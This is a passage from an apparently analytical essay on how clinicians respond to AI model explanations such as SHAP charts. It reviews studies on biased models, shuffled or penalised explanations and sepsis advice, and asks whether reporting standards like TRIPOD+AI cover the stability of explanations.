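| Respiratory failure, standard models: accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased models: accuracy | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain scans: accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Insulin: average error in units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |

Adding an explanation made little difference in any row, and the difference was not statistically significant for the biased models, the brain scans or the insulin doses. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm from biased models, but their result is less definite than that. The interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2, which would be more than half of the 11.3 points lost. Still, most of the harm remained, even though a heatmap that highlights bones in a diagnosis of pneumonia ought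 to be a clear warning. An explanation can be stable and faithful to the model and still fail as a check if clinicians don't recognise what is wrong with it.

The insulin study comes closest to testing how unstable explanations affect clinicians. For ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the features and their contributions without telling the clinicians, so that the explanations made no medical sense. The benefit of AI assistance, measured by a score that combined accuracy with confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed. Junior doctors were especially vulnerable. But shuffling distorts an explanation much more than most refits would, since a refit might only swap two plausible features. A plausible but wrong ranking may do less damage to each decision but be harder to notice.

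In the insulin study, clinicians' confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 without AI to 7.8 with the AI's dose alone and 8.5 with the explanation. Their accuracy also improved at each step, but they saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so some of the gains may come from practice.

He and colleagues also adjusted their explanations to fit medical knowledge. A panel of doctors reviewed early versions, and the team added penalties that discouraged attributions the panel considered unreasonable. The overlap between each explanation's top ten features and those chosen by experts rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the penalties changed only the explanation, not the model that recommends the dose. If that model recommended a wrong dose for an absurd reason, the adjusted explanation might show a sensible reason instead, which would make the mistake harder to catch.

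Doctors don't always follow what the software displays. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians imperfect AI advice on six difficult cases. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Those who saw a less prescriptive kind of advice chose it in only 42.9%. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that weak advice prompted the physicians to reconsider their own assessment. An unstable ranking might sometimes have the same effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

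Clinicians may also infer more from an attribution than it contains. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German cardiovascular staff about three explanations of one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Twelve ranked the SHAP bar chart first. Nine commented positively on what they could learn from it about the prediction's reliability, although SHAP values only divide a prediction among its input features and don't indicate whether it is right. One cardiologist would have used the chart when deciding on medication doses.

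The staff were more cautious about counterfactual explanations, which list changes in the patient's values that would lower the predicted risk. One listed change was a higher haemoglobin level, and a cardiologist warned that this might lead someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. The same warning applies to a SHAP bar chart showing that low haemoglobin raises the predicted risk, although the chart looks less like an instruction.

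The model behind these charts used data from only 118 patients, and each participant saw one example of each explanation. Refitting the model could well have changed the order of the bars, but the participants could not have known this. None of these studies reports showing clinicians how much an explanation varied between reruns or refits. Nagendran and colleagues note that even their recommended doses came without ranges.

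A trial could test this by telling one group of doctors that lactate was the leading feature and another that it led in 80 of 100 refits, then comparing the tests they ordered. Yang and Liu propose a similar experiment for cancer care, in which randomised cases are shown with and without explanations to measure changes in treatment recommendations and confidence. Their experiment would need one more group, whose explanations included how much the results varied between refits.

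### What developers are asked to report

A hospital choosing a model can usually judge the stability of its explanations only from what the developers publish. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the main reporting standard for clinical prediction models, lists 27 items that every such paper should cover, including the sample size, confidence intervals for the model's performance, results for important subgroups, and enough detail to let others run the model on new patients. None of the items in the main checklist covers explanations for individual patients, so a paper can satisfy all 27 without mentioning them. Other researchers could rerun the explainer if they had access to the model, but to study how explanations change when the model is refitted, they would also need the training data and code. The checklist calls only for a statement of whether these are available.

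*Beyond AUC*, a newer guide to prediction models for oncologists, lists missing reporting on interpretability as a critical issue. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, propose three additional checks. Developers should provide both group-level and patient-level explanations and confirm that they make clinical sense. They should repeat the SHAP analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples or with several random seeds. They should also compare the leading features with known disease mechanisms, ideally using a diagram of the assumed causes.

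Zhang and colleagues present these checks as an extension of TRIPOD+AI. They also write that its items 12e and 14 require transparent explanation, but item 12e concerns performance measures and item 14 concerns fairness. A developer who relied on this reading might think that TRIPOD+AI already covers explanations.

The stability check is the most useful of the three, but it leaves important choices open. It fails a model whose most influential features show "substantial rank instability" without defining "substantial" numerically. Developers can use either new random seeds or bootstrap samples, although these capture different sources of variation. The check also doesn't specify whether to compare rankings for the group or for individual patients, so a model could pass with a steady group-level ranking even if the leading feature changed for many patients. The summary of Zhang and colleagues'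 worked example, a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care, names five leading features but gives no figure for their stability.

Zhang and colleagues rightly warn that SHAP values are not evidence of causes, but they would also reject a model whose main explanations depend on features without a plausible disease mechanism. That check makes sense if someone plans to treat the patient by changing those features. It may be too strict for an alarm, because delivered oxygen is a good warning sign even though reducing it would harm the patient.

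Yang and Liu come closest to what a clinician would need by recommending intervals for each patient's attributions. They also advise hospitals to compare explanations between subgroups and to keep monitoring them once a model is in use. Even with an interval, the clinician still has to work out whether the variation would change the decision. For each action the explanation is meant to support, developers could report how much refits disagree and the share of patients for whom the disagreement exceeds a limit set in advance.
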